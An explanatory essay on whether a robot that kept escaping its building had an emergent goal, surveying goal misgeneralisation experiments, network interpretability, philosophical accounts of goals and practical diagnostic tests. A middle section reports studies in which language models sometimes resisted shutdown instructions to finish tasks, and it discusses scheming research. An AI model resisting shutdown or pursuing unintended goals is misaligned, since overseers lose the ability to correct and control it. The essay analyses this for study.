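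It still picked up many coins, because they lay in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers suggest that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent's score hardly changed. Engineers could misjudge a mapping robot's goal in the same way if new ground usually lay beyond a door.

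Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to the robot's case. The agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only represented the ones it already had. A key is a means of opening a chest, much as a doorway is a means of reaching new ground, and the agent kept pursuing keys after it had no use for more.

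The researchers trained several agents for each experiment from different random starts, and the agents behaved consistently. This supports the claim that a robot with entirely new weights could return to the exit. Changing the training levels made a much bigger difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent became far more likely to pursue it. In Shah's version, training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

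### Following the wrong guide

The CoinRun agent received no sign during the test that it had gone wrong, but Shah and colleagues describe an agent that continued despite receiving one.

This agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed from run to run. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one, and its input included these rewards. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, then dropped out at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

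For the test, the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and kept losing points, and over 100 runs did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a failure of skill, whereas following the anti-expert past all the obstacles required skill.

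Of these experiments, this one most resembles the case of a robot that ignores correction. However, the agent received the penalties only as input, and nobody used them to adjust its weights. So the experiment doesn't show that the agent would have kept following the wrong partner after retraining.

Another example from the same paper suggests that retraining can work, though slowly. An agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. It learned to cut so well that it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Because its training never stopped, it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing.

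Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, so these are weak evidence of how common it is. The partner-following agent is better evidence because it came from a project with a different purpose.

### How many telling examples does training need?

Since these early demonstrations, researchers have studied when goal misgeneralisation occurs and how to prevent it. Brown and Young, for example, have a method of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends the problem to honesty. It proves that a system may learn to imitate the process that evaluates its answers rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

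*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how often training has to include situations that separate the intended goal from an unintended one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1 level in 1,000 separates the two goals, a policy that pursues the unintended goal loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore end with a policy that pursues the unintended goal.

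Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls far short of what it could achieve. They measure the shortfall as *regret*:

regret = best possible expected score − the policy's expected score

A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and adds them to training. If a simulated mouse ignores the cheese and runs to a corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps supplying those levels until the mouse goes for the cheese. The researchers proved that, with an ideal adversary, a policy that comes close to minimising its worst regret scores close to the maximum on any new mix of the same levels.

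They tested the method in three simulated mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the keys and chests game. Ordinary training failed in the corner maze and the keys game until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Since 2% had been enough in CoinRun, there seems to be no single percentage engineers can rely on.

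Regret-based training needed fewer separating levels. In the corner maze, every version of it worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The best version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

But the best version used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible score for each maze, and engineers seldom have such an algorithm. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. If no training level separated the goals, the method could work only when the adversary could create such levels by editing others. It also needs a correct reward in those levels, and engineers may not have thought about how to score situations they never expected.

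For the exploring robot, the separating rooms have an unmapped alcove and an already mapped corridor. Engineers who suspected the problem could add some by hand. If their simulator could generate such rooms, an adversary might find them without help, because a robot that drives to the door there scores nothing when it could have scored a point in the alcove.

### What researchers found inside two networks

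In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network, which has 3.5 million weights, guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 new mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could correctly predict whether it would reach the cheese in 82% of cases. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

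The researchers examined 32,768 *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network calculates from an image, about halfway through the network. These activations form 128 grids, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single activation in one of these 11 grids, at a spot with no cheese, the mouse often went to that part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

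One stored value can thus represent a place and affect every turn on the way there, so an engineer could redirect such a network without retraining it. But the control was only partial. The mouse sometimes did not go to the edited spot, just as it sometimes did not go to the real cheese, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 grids. The network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

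The 11 grids also represent the goal that the trainers intended. The corner corresponds more closely to the robot's exit, but the evidence about how the network represents the corner is weaker. Adding a certain pattern of activations could draw the mouse more strongly towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse go there less often.

A network can hold a target in this way without searching for a route. The maze network may have learned only to turn the mouse towards whatever place the grids mark. A network that searches would predict where different courses of action lead and choose among them. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* in 2019 for a trained network that uses such a search to pursue an objective it represents internally. That objective may differ from the one its designers intended. Langosco's and Shah's groups both point out that goal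 misgeneralisation can occur without search.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of search in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers had not given it an explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

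The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and the agent seemed to abandon those that didn't work. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

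The researchers edited these routes to test whether they guided the agent's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short path or a long one, and changed its activations to favour the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar strength. Edits to a box's planned route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

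The Sokoban agent used its plans to pursue the goal its trainers had set. The maze network sometimes pursued an unintended goal, but the researchers did not show that it searched. A robot that planned its way to an exit against its designers' intentions would combine planning with an unintended goal, which neither study demonstrates. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

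### A goal or a rule of thumb?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal and merely follows the rule "go right", with learned jumps to get past obstacles. A robot might follow the rule "approach doors" in the same way. Its returns to the exit would then be a learned response, as the leftover-policy reading holds, and calling that response a "goal" would be misleading.

One of Langosco's experiments supports the sceptic, because "go right" describes the agent's behaviour better than any destination does. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. During training, a separate part of the system had learned to estimate future reward, and its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall. An agent trying to reach that spot should have stopped there, but this one went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

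Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining goals in terms of behaviour. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. This is enough for an engineer who only wants to predict where the robot will go. But a robot that follows the rule "approach doors" also counts as having a goal under this definition, so it doesn't answer the sceptic.

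A better answer is that the behaviour is flexible. An agent needs a different sequence of moves in each level to get to the right, and a robot needs a different route through each room to reach the door. In a small grid-world, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path was better explained by a target square or by a set of responses without a target. When an agent kept travelling to the place where its goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a target. When an agent had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the probability was 0.07. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

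The maze network is even harder to explain with a simple rule. If it only followed "go to the top right", raising one activation on its internal map of the cheese should not have sent the mouse elsewhere. Editing the Sokoban agent's plans gave stronger evidence of the same kind. The sceptic may well be right about CoinRun, but these two networks show that training can produce more than a simple rule.

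The last column of the table suggests one way to distinguish the two in the robot's case. A robot that merely goes through doorways may come back in through an open door or continue through the next one it detects, while a robot whose goal is to be outside will stay out. IR77's battery supposedly died in the road, so we can't tell from its reported trip which it would have done.

### When the goal comes from an instruction

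Robots that run on language models receive their tasks in words, which gives them another way to persist in unwanted behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that in more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, several models sometimes continued a simple task despite an instruction to allow a shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for an experiment of this kind than an acquired goal of staying on. The model had one instruction to finish a set of maths problems and another that would end its work early, and it was unclear which took priority.

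The researchers tested this by making the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro clearer. Without advance warning, the model complied with the shutdown immediately in 7% of runs. When they told it beforehand that it must comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in another 1,000 runs where they told it a newer model would replace it. When the shutdown came after the model had finished its task, it again complied every time.

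Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim that their wording would work in every situation, and another group's clarified instructions reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it. A critic replied in the comments that staying on is useful for almost any task. On this view, a model may still reason that it should avoid shutdown but give more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers answered that the results can be explained without a motive beyond finishing the assigned task, though they don't rule out a more general one.

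Suppose a household robot has instructions to water the terrace plants and to stay indoors. If it keeps going to the terrace door but stops once its owner says that staying indoors comes first, the conflicting instructions are enough to explain its behaviour. The case for an emergent goal would be stronger if the robot kept going to the door when its instructions were clear and it had nothing to do outside.

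### What IR77 would have had to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. Second, some other objective must correlate with the intended one in training but not later. To meet these conditions, IR77 must have learned to navigate from feedback in many different surroundings, and leaving must usually have earned it a good score.

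No published report describes IR77 being trained with a reward or in varied surroundings. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied had trained for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes. A physical robot making one decision per second would need more than six years to take that many steps. Promobot could have trained IR77 in a simulator or used a method that needed far fewer steps, but no report mentions either.

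The robot's reported task also makes it less likely that training favoured the exit. If the engineers had rewarded IR77 for returning to its designated spot after an hour of roaming, leaving and staying out would have lowered its score. Training could still have favoured the exit if they rewarded only roaming, but that is a guess about a training process that may never have taken place.

Copies of a network share any goal it acquired in training. So if Kivokurtsev was right that other Promobots were not trying to escape, an emergent goal could explain the difference only if IR77 had been trained separately.

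The two rounds of reprogramming do not rule out this reading. If the company replaced a learned network twice but trained each new one with the same scoring in the same surroundings, the goal could have formed again each time. But a wrong setting could also have remained through both changes and caused the robot to keep returning without any learning.

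## What would make the goal real

The behaviour of a robot like IR77 can be both a residue of its training and directed at a real goal, because "residue of training" describes where a behaviour came from and "goal" describes how it works. People who argue about such robots tend to treat the two as alternatives.

A robot's behaviour may be programmed, learned, or neither, for example if it results from damage. Whatever its origin, the behaviour is *goal-directed* if it changes when its outcome loses value or when the action no longer produces the outcome. Combining the three origins with the two structures, goal-directed or not, gives six possible robots, all of which go to the same exit.

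| Origin | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Written in | Replays a stored list of wheel movements that ends at the exit | Plans a route to the exit's stored coordinates and finds another if something blocks it |
| Learned | Turns right at a grey wall because that turn once earned points | Finds any way out of the building because training favoured getting outside |
| Neither | Curves towards the exit because one wheel has worn down | Plans routes to the exit because a memory fault changed its stored destination |

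The robot with the memory fault is a strange but possible case. Nobody chose the exit and no training favoured it, yet the robot will go round a crate to get there.

A robot that stops using the east door after a correction may still leave by the west one. In that case its goal is left over from before the correction, but it is still a goal. The same may be true of the simulated agents that Brown and Young trained. Proof that a behaviour is left over from training is therefore not evidence against a goal. Whether a robot has a goal depends on what a goal is, and there are several competing accounts.

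### Purpose as steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose in a way that applies to both machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" starts from the idea that behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target. To reach that condition, a machine needs signals from the target at some point. In the clearest cases, the machine keeps using these signals to correct its course according to how far off it still is, which engineers call *negative feedback*. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but nothing in the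 gun makes it do so, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose of its own.

By this standard, thermostats and homing missiles have purposes. A robot that replays a list of wheel movements is like the clock, while one that keeps comparing its position with the exit's coordinates is like the torpedo. Walter's light-seeking tortoises also have purposes. If daylight draws a robot to an open door in the same way, its purpose is to reach the light rather than the exit.

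The account has trouble explaining pursuit of a goal that no longer exists. If builders wall up the exit, a robot with the old coordinates still drives to the spot and corrects its course on the way. No signal can be coming from the exit. The robot is reducing its distance to the stored coordinates, which have taken the place of the target.

### Goals that earn their place in a prediction

People can predict a system's behavior from its physics or its design, but for some systems it is much easier to assume that they have certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He argued that if the stance reliably predicts what a system does, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

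Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" gives a condition that limits when we can attribute goals. A pattern in some data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 movements from a robot's trips to the exit, starting in fifty different rooms. If "it takes the shortest open route outside" can replace most of that list, the goal is a real pattern in the robot's behaviour.

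*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how the verdict varies with the system. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is at the other end. It plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its weights. Similarly, a pilot trying to escape a homing missile does better to assume that it is after the aircraft than to calculate how its fins will move.

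This means the exit-seeking robot's network can have a goal even if it only reacts to each camera image. But describing it as having a goal must predict its behavior better than a simpler description does. If the robot only ever travels down one corridor, "it moves right" predicts its path just as well as "it wants to get out".

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that several interpretations can predict equally well in different contexts, so nobody who accepts Dennett's account can claim to measure goal-directedness as an objective property. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system. That is a fair limit on what a score means, but some interpretations still fit badly, so they are not all equally good.

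### Belief and desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a stricter standard in 1990. They argued that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on both. An action that depends on a desire for its outcome should change when the outcome loses value, as lever-pressing did in rats that had come to dislike the food. If the action also depends on a belief that it produces the outcome, it should change when it stops doing so.

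Approaching something is weak evidence of a goal. In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger arranged for a food bowl to retreat from chicks at twice their speed when they ran towards it, and to come to them when they ran away. The chicks kept running towards it. An engineer could test a robot similarly, with a gate that closes when the robot drives at it and opens when the robot backs off. If the robot was still driving at the gate a week later, its approach would not depend on what approaching achieved.

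Thermostats and ordinary homing missiles fail this standard. If an electrician connects a heating thermostat to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat will switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on as the room gets colder. If a missile's fin controls are reversed, the missile will turn away from its target and keep turning. Both devices respond to the size of the error but cannot detect that their own action is making it worse.

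The standard can also be unfair to robots. Most trained networks keep the same weights while in use, so a robot might fail at the gate because it can't learn there, even if it would plan correctly with accurate information. Engineers would have to give it that information in a usable form, such as an updated map, before treating its failure as evidence that it has no goal.

### Something inside that stands for the exit

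Other accounts require the goal to exist inside the system. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a "cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. The reasoning is that a future event can't guide present behaviour, so something that exists now must stand for it. For learning machines they define a goal as a pair:

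g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For an exit-seeking robot, z could be the exit's coordinates and R the negative of the remaining distance.

Read literally, this definition gives odd results. A thermostat has both parts, since its dial represents a temperature and its circuit measures the gap. So does a missile that flies to stored coordinates. A heat-seeking missile may have no representation of a hit, although only it can follow an aircraft through a turn. Likewise, a route planner with the exit in its settings clearly qualifies, but a trained network that finds every exit qualifies only if researchers can locate a representation of the exit inside it. The maze network is the best example of researchers finding one, because changing one internal value could redirect the mouse.

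Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers should expect to find a goal inside the system. A mouse can pursue cheese while detecting only something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal is outside its head. They also tried to identify goals from the inside by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the result is a reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights. It is weaker evidence against studying activations, where the researchers who edited the maze network got their result.

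*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed for managing the risks of AI systems. The test builds the inside view into its scale, whose lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". AlphaGo's policy network shows why one should not assume that a lack of goal representation and purely reactive behavior go together. The test also counts resistance to adversarial redirection as a sign of a stable goal, but a robot with a stubborn habit resists redirection too.

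None of these accounts is generally accepted, and they matter to an engineer mainly where they lead to different conclusions. A robot would have a goal under the feedback, prediction and belief-and-desire accounts if it found new doors from new rooms, backed away from the trick gate and stayed indoors once leaving achieved nothing. For anyone who requires an internal representation, this behavior would be a good reason to look for one.

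### Two ways to put a number on it

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two families of explanation for a recorded path. A *device* reacts directly to its inputs, while an *agent* chooses moves that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If each family starts with even odds, then

P(agent | path) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed moves if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over possible reaction rules.

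The test used a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Devices could react only to the type of square in front of them and their own last move. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. They also strongly favoured a device when the system followed walls, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid them. When the system went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. They favoured an agent by about 98,000 to one even when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach by reacting to walls.

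The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In this version, they did not include a device that replays a stored route, so a robot replaying the straight path to the balloon would count as an agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It shows how much better one can predict a system's moves by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

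MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, aₜ is the robot's move in situation sₜ, and n is the number of moves available. The term π_β(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that an imaginary robot pursuing the goal with consistency β would make that move. At β = 0 the imaginary robot moves at random, and as β grows it makes the best move more reliably. The calculation adds up the prediction's advantage over guessing at each step, averages the total over the real robot's runs (E), and uses the β that gives the best predictions. "Maximum entropy" means that the imaginary robot is as random as its level of success allows, so the prediction assumes nothing else about it.

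MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always does, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options.

Now take a robot that can move in four directions and is ten moves from the exit, with only one shortest path. It follows that path exactly. Exit-seeking predicts each move with probability 1, while a random guess is right with probability 1/4, so the score is

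10 × (ln 1 − ln ¼) = 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9

The *nat* is a unit of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale. A score of 13.9 nats means the path is about a million times more probable if the robot is seeking the exit than if it is moving at random, which is strong evidence against random movement.

But a scripted robot that replays those ten moves also scores 13.9, because the formula uses only the moves. The score is therefore strong evidence against wandering but no evidence against a script.

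### Why the rooms have to vary

The engineers could build three more rooms to tell the two robots apart. In each new room, the exit is again ten moves away along a single shortest path, but the script doesn't lead to it. The engineers would use all four rooms equally often and count a run as a success if the robot reached the exit within ten moves.

The exit-seeking robot still scores 13.9. The scripted robot gets out of only one room, so the best single prediction is that it goes straight to the exit a quarter of the time and otherwise moves at random. That prediction scores about 12.5 in the original room and −0.3 in each of the others, for an average of 2.9. With twenty rooms, the scripted robot's average would fall to about 0.5.

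Testing the robot in varied rooms does not rule out every other explanation. If the visible doorway led out in all twenty rooms, a robot that had learned to approach any visible doorway would behave just like one seeking the exit. The test rooms, like the training rooms, therefore have to include some where the two robots would behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when circumstances change, but they leave this to later work.

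MEG has other limits. A robot in a sealed room scores zero even if it is trying to get out, because every move is equally useless for escaping. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point with a mouse in a maze without cheese. A robot that avoids the exit as efficiently as possible can score as high as one that seeks it, because MEG also counts consistent pursuit of the opposite outcome. Engineers may also miss a goal if they measure the wrong outcome. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

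Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals can be specified in endless detail. The robot might be after this exit, any exit, daylight or a place without people. Experiments can distinguish these goals when they lead to different behaviour. For example, an exit onto a dark street could show whether the robot is after daylight or any exit. If two descriptions never lead to different behaviour, the choice between them is a philosophical question that doesn't affect where the robot will go.

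Newer work tries to correct for what a system is able to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether models use their abilities towards a given goal, and finds that most do not use them fully. Likewise, if a robot can't push open a new kind of door, its failure to leave that way doesn't show that it has stopped trying to get out.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They instructed it to reach a marked square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, then rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no statistically significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the model responds to the goal's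 position rather than to a memorised layout.

Adding a key that opened nothing made the model less reliable. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A system can pursue its assigned goal competently and still be drawn to something that only looks like part of the task. An observer who saw only those detours might think the model's goal was to collect keys.

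The researchers could also use the model's activations to recover a rough map of its position and the goal's, along with its plans for several moves ahead. Most of its moves were consistent with that map. Recovering such a map helps distinguish a robot that heads for the wrong place because its map is wrong from one that is pursuing something else. But the model was given its goal in an instruction, so the study does not show that the method would uncover a goal nobody had specified.

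### Triangles, apes and robots

People readily see goals in movement. In a study published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. When asked to describe what happened, only one student did so almost entirely in geometrical terms, and nearly all the others told a story about living beings. A machine with an electronic face that rolls up to a real door encourages people to see a goal far more than those shapes do.

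Researchers can also read too much into behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems supposedly pursue hidden goals of their own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace later made systematic recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting his signs. Nim's longest "sentence" used sixteen signs to beg for an orange.

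Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in some research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that presupposes intentions. Kivokurtsev's remark about IR77 has all three. He gave no count and no comparison, and his word "persistently" already suggests effort.

They also argue that an alarming scenario can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model might waver between finishing its task and shutting down in the same way it would waver between two desserts, but only the first looks like a fight for survival. Engineers could check for this in the robot by forbidding a broom cupboard instead of the exit. If the robot returned to the cupboard just as often, its returns to the exit would not indicate a desire for freedom.

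It is sometimes reasonable to attribute a goal to a robot, because doing so can help predict its behavior. An engineer who describes the robot only as "turning left, then right" has no reason to expect it to leave by the west door after its correction at the east one, and a list of its millions of weights is no help. An engineer who considers that it may be trying to get outside would check the west door before the robot reached it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that words for intentions can be part of a reasonable description, but they object to using such words before ruling out simpler explanations. One of them, Mario Giulianelli, also worked on the grid study by Arghal and colleagues.

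### If the robot leaves either way

Whether the robot has a goal makes no difference to safety the first time it escapes. A robot in the road can cause an accident whether it got there because of a worn wheel, an old habit or a goal. In each case, the immediate response is to fetch the robot and shut the gate.

Which explanation is correct starts to matter once the door is locked. If the robot is following a script, drifting on a worn wheel or repeating leftover responses, it will probably keep returning to the same place, and one lock may be enough. A robot whose goal is to be outside, or one with a human operator, may look for another exit or wait by the door until a visitor opens it. The engineers then have to secure every way out, including any they haven't thought of.

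Summerfield and colleagues respond to a similar objection that an AI model able to do harm is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to do so. They agree that ability alone creates a risk, but consider it a different order of risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The same holds for a robot that can open doors but does so only on request.

If a robot has a goal, engineers can rely less on a barrier that has worked before, because the robot may find a way around it. But whether a robot has a goal doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A half-tonne delivery robot that blindly follows a bad route could do far more harm than a small vacuum cleaner that looks for clever ways to reach the street.

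Having a goal also wouldn't mean that the robot feels anything. None of these accounts of goals involves pleasure, distress or any other experience, and under some of them a torpedo has a purpose and a thermostat has a goal. A robot could search all night for a way out without minding that the doors were locked. The strangers who wrote letters to save IR77 worried that it might suffer, but even proof that it was trying to leave would not have shown that it could suffer.

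## Tests that tell the four readings apart

All four readings predict that the robot will head for the exit again, so engineers learn little by watching it do so. They learn more by changing one thing about the robot or the building and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes. The best tests are those where the readings predict different results. Several take less than an afternoon.

### Eight tests, from cheap to expensive

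The table lists eight tests, roughly in order of cost to a company that owns a second robot of the same model. It assumes that a robot with a goal can plan well enough to pursue it. Except in the first row, the last column describes how a robot following a stored route would behave, because a human operator could imitate any of the results in the other rows.

| Test | Emergent goal | Leftover policy | Sensor artefact | Scripted path |
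|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | No stored destination; movements differ from trip to trip | No stored destination; same movements in the same places | Sensor readings or estimated position don't match the real room | A waypoint at the exit, or an operator's command before each trip |
| Vary the starting point | Reaches the exit even from unfamiliar rooms | Reaches it only from places like those in training | Reaches it where it can detect the cue; a worn wheel leads elsewhere | Drives to the same stored place |
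| Swap software with a sibling, both ways | Behaviour moves with the learned weights | Behaviour moves with the learned weights | Behaviour usually stays with the robot, or both robots show it | Behaviour moves with the stored settings |
| Move the door | Finds the new door | Usually goes to the old place | Follows light or open space to the new door; a worn wheel leads to the old place | Goes to the old place |
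| Block the old route but leave a clear detour | Takes the detour | Usually pushes at the barrier or stops | Could do either | Usually pushes or stops; some route planners take the detour |
| Cover lights and beacons | Still finds the exit | May lose its way if it learned to respond to them | Stops going there if they were the cause | No change |
| Remove whatever made the exit valuable | Stops going | Keeps going | Keeps going | Keeps going |
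| Inspect and edit the learned network | Changing one internal value can redirect the whole trip | Edits change particular turns | The network represents the room wrongly, or plays no part | Edits don't change the destination |

An hour with the logs may be enough to find the cause. The engineers search every file the robot loads at start-up for a point near the exit, and check whether a remote command arrived just before the robot set off. They also find the robot's real position with a tape measure and compare it with the robot's estimate. Logs are much less useful for telling a leftover policy from an emergent goal, because in both cases a learned network chooses the movements and no file contains a destination.

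For the second test, the engineers should start the robot from at least a dozen places, including a side room with no view of the exit. For comparison, they also need to count how often it reaches an ordinary stretch of wall, because a wandering robot will often find an open door by chance.

Before swapping software between robot A, which heads for the exit, and robot B, which doesn't, the engineers should run B in A's room with B's own software, since B may never have faced that door. They then swap the software, leave each robot's calibration in place, and run both again. If B now heads for the exit and A stays, the cause was in what they copied. If A still goes and B stays, the cause is in A's hardware or calibration, or somebody is steering A. If both go, A probably has two faults. If neither goes, the behaviour may depend on A's software and hardware together, or the reinstallation may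 have cleared a fault such as a corrupted map.

Copying in only one direction is less informative. If A behaves well with B's software, the engineers can't tell whether the new software or the restart fixed the problem. But if B starts heading for the exit with A's software, a restart can't explain it. The engineers can then copy one file at a time, settings first and then learned weights, to find out whether the cause is a stored waypoint or something the network learned.

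Moving the door usually requires no construction. In a room with two doors, the engineers can lock the usual one and open the other. If the robot navigates by a map, they also have to update the map. Otherwise, a trip to the old door may show only that the map was out of date.

Covering the lights takes longer than it sounds, because robots respond to signals people can't see, such as the infra-red beacons on some charging docks. Engineers can repeat the run after dark, and then with a bright lamp in the opposite corner. To test an exploring robot, they instead give it a finished map of the area outside.

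A *devaluation test*, which psychologists have used on rats, removes whatever made the exit valuable. If a charger stands outside, the engineers start the robot with a full battery. But a low battery may itself trigger a learned turn towards the door. A robot with that habit would stay inside when fully charged and would seem to have a goal. The engineers should therefore also run it with a low battery and a working charger in the room, marked on its map. If it now uses the indoor charger, it was probably going out to recharge.

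This test is hard to run mainly because the engineers must know what made the exit valuable, and nobody chose that if the goal is emergent. If training gave the robot the goal of being outside for its own sake, there is no charger to make redundant. The engineers can instead build a closed porch beyond the door and add it to the map, so that the door no longer leads outside.

Tests on the network itself come last because they require specialists, who may spend weeks looking for a representation of the exit. If they find one, editing it is a strong test, as it was with the maze network. A failed search doesn't rule one out, because the network may represent the exit in a form they didn't look for.

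Whatever the test, a single run proves little. Brown and Young, who ran each pair of objects 100 times, also counted the runs in which an agent reached neither. Engineers could do the same with pairs of places, and borrow the researchers' check for consistent choices. If each place has a fixed score for the robot, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

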